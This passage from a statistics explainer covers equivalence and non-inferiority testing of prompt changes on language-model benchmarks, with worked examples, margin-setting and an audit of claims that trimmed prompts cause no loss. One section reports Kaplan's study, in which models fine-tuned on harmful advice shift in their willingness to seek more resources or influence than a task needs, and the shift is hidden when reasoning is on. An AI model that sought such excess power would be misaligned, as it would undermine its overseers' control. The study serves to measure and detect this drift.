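3. Reject both assumptions, because both p-values are below 0.05, and conclude that the effect is smaller than 2 points in either direction. By convention, the evaluator reports the larger p-value, 0.029.

A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The interval is −0.5 ± 1.645 × 0.79, or about −1.8 to +0.8, which is entirely inside the ±2 margin. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

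A non-inferiority test uses only step 1 because it tests only for too much harm. It suits measures such as coding accuracy, where an improvement is welcome. If the estimate were +1.5 points with the same standard error, the 90% interval would be +0.2 to +2.8, so the instruction would pass the non-inferiority test but fail the equivalence test. An equivalence test is better for a refusal rate, because a change in either direction can harm users.

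The evaluator also has to choose the error level in advance. In the example, a non-inferiority test succeeds at the 5% level but fails at the stricter 2.5% level. Medical researchers use both levels. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) examined 145 publications of non-inferiority trials that stated an error level. Of these, 51 used a one-sided 2.5% level and 32 used a one-sided 5% level.

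### Questions needed to rule out harm

The number of questions needed is

n = (1.645 + z)² × (D + P/K)/m²

where m is the margin, written as a fraction, and D, P and K are the same as in the power formula. For 80% power when the true effect is zero, z is 0.84 in a non-inferiority test and 1.28 in an equivalence test. With the variances of the 500-question example and a margin of 2 points, the requirements are:

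| Answers per question and prompt (K) | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,010 questions | 2,780 questions |
| 10 | 480 questions | 660 questions |

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the formula with 0.84 and describes it as a requirement for equivalence. Lakens's formula uses 1.28 because an estimate can be either too high or too low to pass. A two-sided equivalence test planned with Singh's figures will therefore have less than 80% power.

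A small true loss makes harm much harder to rule out. If the instruction lowers accuracy by 1 point, the true effect is only 1 point from the 2-point margin, and a non-inferiority test at K = 10 needs about 1,920 questions instead of the 480 it needs when there is no loss.

Claims about several benchmarks also need more data. To claim that an instruction does no unacceptable harm on any of 20 benchmarks, the evaluator has to show non-inferiority on every one. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure rules out the claim. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a harmless instruction passes all 20 only about 1% of the time.

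### Setting a margin

Setting a margin means judging which losses are acceptable, so it can't be done with statistics alone. Reinaud and colleagues describe the margin as the loss of effectiveness acceptable given a new treatment's benefits, such as lower cost or better safety. The break-even calculation for brevity follows the same reasoning.

Another approach is to find the smallest difference that people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre scale for back pain, on which patients begin to report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 millimetres. An evaluator could show people pairs of answers and find the smallest gap in quality ratings at which they notice a difference.

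Past improvements can set an upper limit on the margin. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin should be smaller than the lowest plausible advantage of the standard treatment over a placebo. Otherwise, a drug that does nothing could pass as non-inferior. Similarly, if a new model beats the old one by 1.5 points and the margin is 2 points, an added instruction could erase the whole improvement without counting as a side effect.

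Research on language models often justifies margins less directly. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gaps between two groups of models were 30 to 48 points. Five points is small by comparison, but that doesn't show that users would accept such a loss. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. This reason is also weak, because averaging many ratings can reveal a difference much smaller than the disagreement between individual raters. Both papers also report results for other margins.

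When no practical limit is available, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researcher has enough power to detect. That is a poor choice for side effects, because evaluators with the smallest benchmarks would get the widest margins.

Critics can reasonably object that margins are arbitrary. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of routing text through a model's components, found 5 of 10 pairs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, and all 10 equivalent with a margin of 0.03. But relying on significance alone doesn't avoid the judgment, because the size of the benchmark then determines which losses receive attention, such as those above 3.1 points in one test and those above 0.8 in another. Readers who disagree with an explicit margin can criticise it and apply their own to the published interval. In the worked example,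 someone willing to accept a 2-point loss can keep the instruction, while someone willing to accept only 1 point needs more data.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results is a more serious problem, because a wider margin can turn a failure into a success. Registering the margin in advance is rare even in medicine, where Reinaud and colleagues found a registered margin for only 30 of 327 non-inferiority trials first posted in 2022 and 2023. An evaluator without a registered margin can still state which effects the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such results "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. One of its replications could rule out only effects larger than 0.427 standard deviations, so the paper classifies it as inconclusive.

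Small losses can also accumulate. Ten instructions that each lower the score by 0.5 points could all count as harmless under a 2-point margin, yet together lower it by 5 points. Developers should therefore test each new instruction and occasionally compare the whole prompt with a fixed older version.

### Claims of no harm

Anthropic reported "no measurable loss" after cutting more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, which is a non-inferiority claim without a stated margin. Suppose the measured loss was zero and the variances were the same as in the 500-question example. With 500 questions and one answer each, the 90% interval would still include a true loss of up to 2.6 points. With 2,000 questions and ten answers each, the limit would be about 0.6 points. Internal evaluations had also shown no drop from the April 2026 length limit, but a broader set later showed one.

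To assess the claim, readers would need:

- the margin, and whether Anthropic chose it before seeing the results
- the number of questions and of answers per question in every evaluation, including any that Anthropic did not rely on
- the paired difference between the old and new prompts, with an interval
- the numbers of tasks lost and gained
- the behaviours that the evaluations did not cover.

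Besides deleting instructions, Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and verification into Skills, which Claude loads when it needs them, and replaced a rule against most code comments with a request to match the surrounding code. The lack of an overall loss does not show that each removed instruction was useless, since some may have helped and others may have done harm. A benchmark that checks only whether programs work also cannot measure whether the comments improved.

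The Claude Code team acknowledges some of these limits. When Willison (2026) asked in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* whether the team could be completely confident that a system prompt change improved the output, Cat Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence". Wu said the team runs trusted external evaluations and a larger internal set, and mainly optimises for completing tasks correctly. It is still building evaluations for behaviours that annoy users, such as stopping mid-task to ask whether to continue. Only the most capable models received the shorter prompt, so the claim does not extend to older ones.

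Claims without margins are common elsewhere too. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with released question-level results for the relevant tasks. Of the 11 claims Singh could assess, 10 were based on benchmarks with enough questions to test a 2-point margin, assuming typical turnover for similar models.

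Singh also analysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed and original models, each on one task. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, 121 showed equivalence and 390 showed a significant difference, and the published counts imply that 11 showed both. The other 1,207 (71%) showed neither. At the sample sizes people use, undecided results are therefore far more common than significant but trivial ones.

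Singh recommends that anyone claiming equivalence declare a margin, run a paired test against it, report turnover alongside the net change, compare the number of questions with the number required, and release the question-level results. The same standard would work for prompts.

### Null tests and positive controls

An instruction that has side effects can still pass an equivalence test. If a software error left the instruction out of prompt B, the two prompts would be identical and, with enough data, would pass. A benchmark that is too easy could also hide a drop in performance. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the instruction had its intended effect, such as shorter answers, and that the test can detect a known drop in performance.

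Kaplan's study of faster and cheaper models included a null test and two positive controls. In the null test, the unmodified model answered every prompt twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so a clear difference would reveal a fault in the grading or analysis. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to +0.08. The positive controls were shortcuts that had lowered ratings by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. The new study measured losses of 1.07 and 1.67 points, in the same order as before, but the sizes depended on the prompts and settings.

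With a preset margin of 0.3 points, the 4-bit version of Qwen was equivalent to the original 16-bit version (+0.01, interval −0.10 to +0.12). A 3-bit version was worse (−0.70, interval −0.85 to −0.55). The results for individual domains do not establish equivalence, although Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit version was indistinguishable from the original in every domain at a resolution of 0.3 points. On Chinese prose, the interval was −0.42 to +0.10, so a loss larger than the margin remains possible.

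*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adapts the method to unwanted changes in behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then asked the models 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would seek more resources or influence than a task required. The score is the percentage of answers in which the model declined to seek more. Kaplan compared each model with one trained only on correct advice, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

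In the null test, 40 configurations answered every question twice, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two cases, as chance would predict. In the positive control, training Qwen3.5-9B entirely on harmful advice lowered its score by 12 points, with an interval of 8 to 17. Kaplan had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments but did not fix it as a formal margin before the measurements. The results below are therefore exclusion bounds:

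| Change to Qwen3.5-9B | Estimated effect (points) | 90% interval | Within ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 75% harmful answers, reasoning on | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | Yes |
| Training with 25% harmful answers, reasoning off | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | No |
| 100 harmful examples in the prompt, reasoning on | +0.9 | −0.6 to +2.5 | Yes |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked almost unchanged when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower than the model trained on correct advice. A finding of equivalence therefore applies only to the settings tested. The interval of −2.9 to +0.9 is also somewhat too narrow, because it doesn't account for differences of up to about 3 points between servers.

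The harmful examples in the prompt are the closest parallel to an added instruction. They hardly changed the score, but with them the model left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered, compared with none when the examples were correct. It often kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have missed this side effect.

### The probability that the harm exceeds the margin

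Equivalence tests control how often an evaluator wrongly rules out harm, but only a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a particular instruction does too much harm. If the prior and the measurement error are both normally distributed, the updated estimate is

(μ/τ² + d/SE²)/(1/τ² + 1/SE²)

where μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and d is the measured effect. The variance of the updated distribution is 1/(1/τ² + 1/SE²). The share of that distribution below −2 is the probability that the instruction costs more than 2 points.

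The table shows this probability for the 500-question benchmark with one answer per prompt, where the estimate was −3.0, and for the worked example with ten, where it was −0.5:

| Prior for the true effect | Estimate −3.0, standard error 1.6 | Estimate −0.5, standard error 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (all effects equally plausible) | 73% | 3% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 point | 9% | 0.3% |
| Mean −2, standard deviation 1 point | 63% | 7% |

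The prior centred on 0 would suit an evaluator whose earlier tests of similar instructions mostly found small effects. The prior centred on −2 would be reasonable if similar instructions had usually done harm. For the noisier test, switching from the first to the second raises the probability from 9% to 63%. For the more precise test, the probability stays low under all three priors.

With a flat prior, the probability for the worked example equals the non-inferiority test's p-value of 0.029, but the two differ under other priors.

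The Bayesian answer is useful for decisions because a developer can weight the probability of each loss by how much harm it would do. To avoid picking a prior that favours a particular result, the evaluator should choose it before the test, base it on past results where possible, and show how the answer changes under other priors. Lakens recommends reporting Bayesian and conventional results side by side, since they answer different questions.

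### Verdicts for different intervals

With a margin of 2 points, the evaluator can treat harm as shown if the whole 90% interval lies below −2, excluded if it all lies above −2, and undecided if it includes −2. The table also lists the 95% interval, which determines significance. If the result is undecided, the evaluator needs more data or, if none is available, has to weigh the drawbacks of keeping the instruction against those of removing it.

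| Estimate (points) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Significant | Verdict on a loss of more than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | −6.3 to −3.7 | −6.5 to −3.5 | Yes | Harm shown |
| −3.0 | −4.3 to −1.7 | −4.5 to −1.5 | Yes | Undecided: the loss is real but may be below 2 points |
| −3.0 | −5.6 to −0.4 | −6.1 to +0.1 | No | Undecided: the loss may be serious |
| 0.0 | −2.6 to +2.6 | −3.1 to +3.1 | No | Undecided, despite an estimate of zero |
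| −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Yes | Harm excluded: the loss is real but acceptable |
| −0.5 | −1.8 to +0.8 | −2.0 to +1.0 | No | Harm excluded |
| +3.0 | +1.7 to +4.3 | +1.5 to +4.5 | Yes | Harm excluded: accuracy improved |
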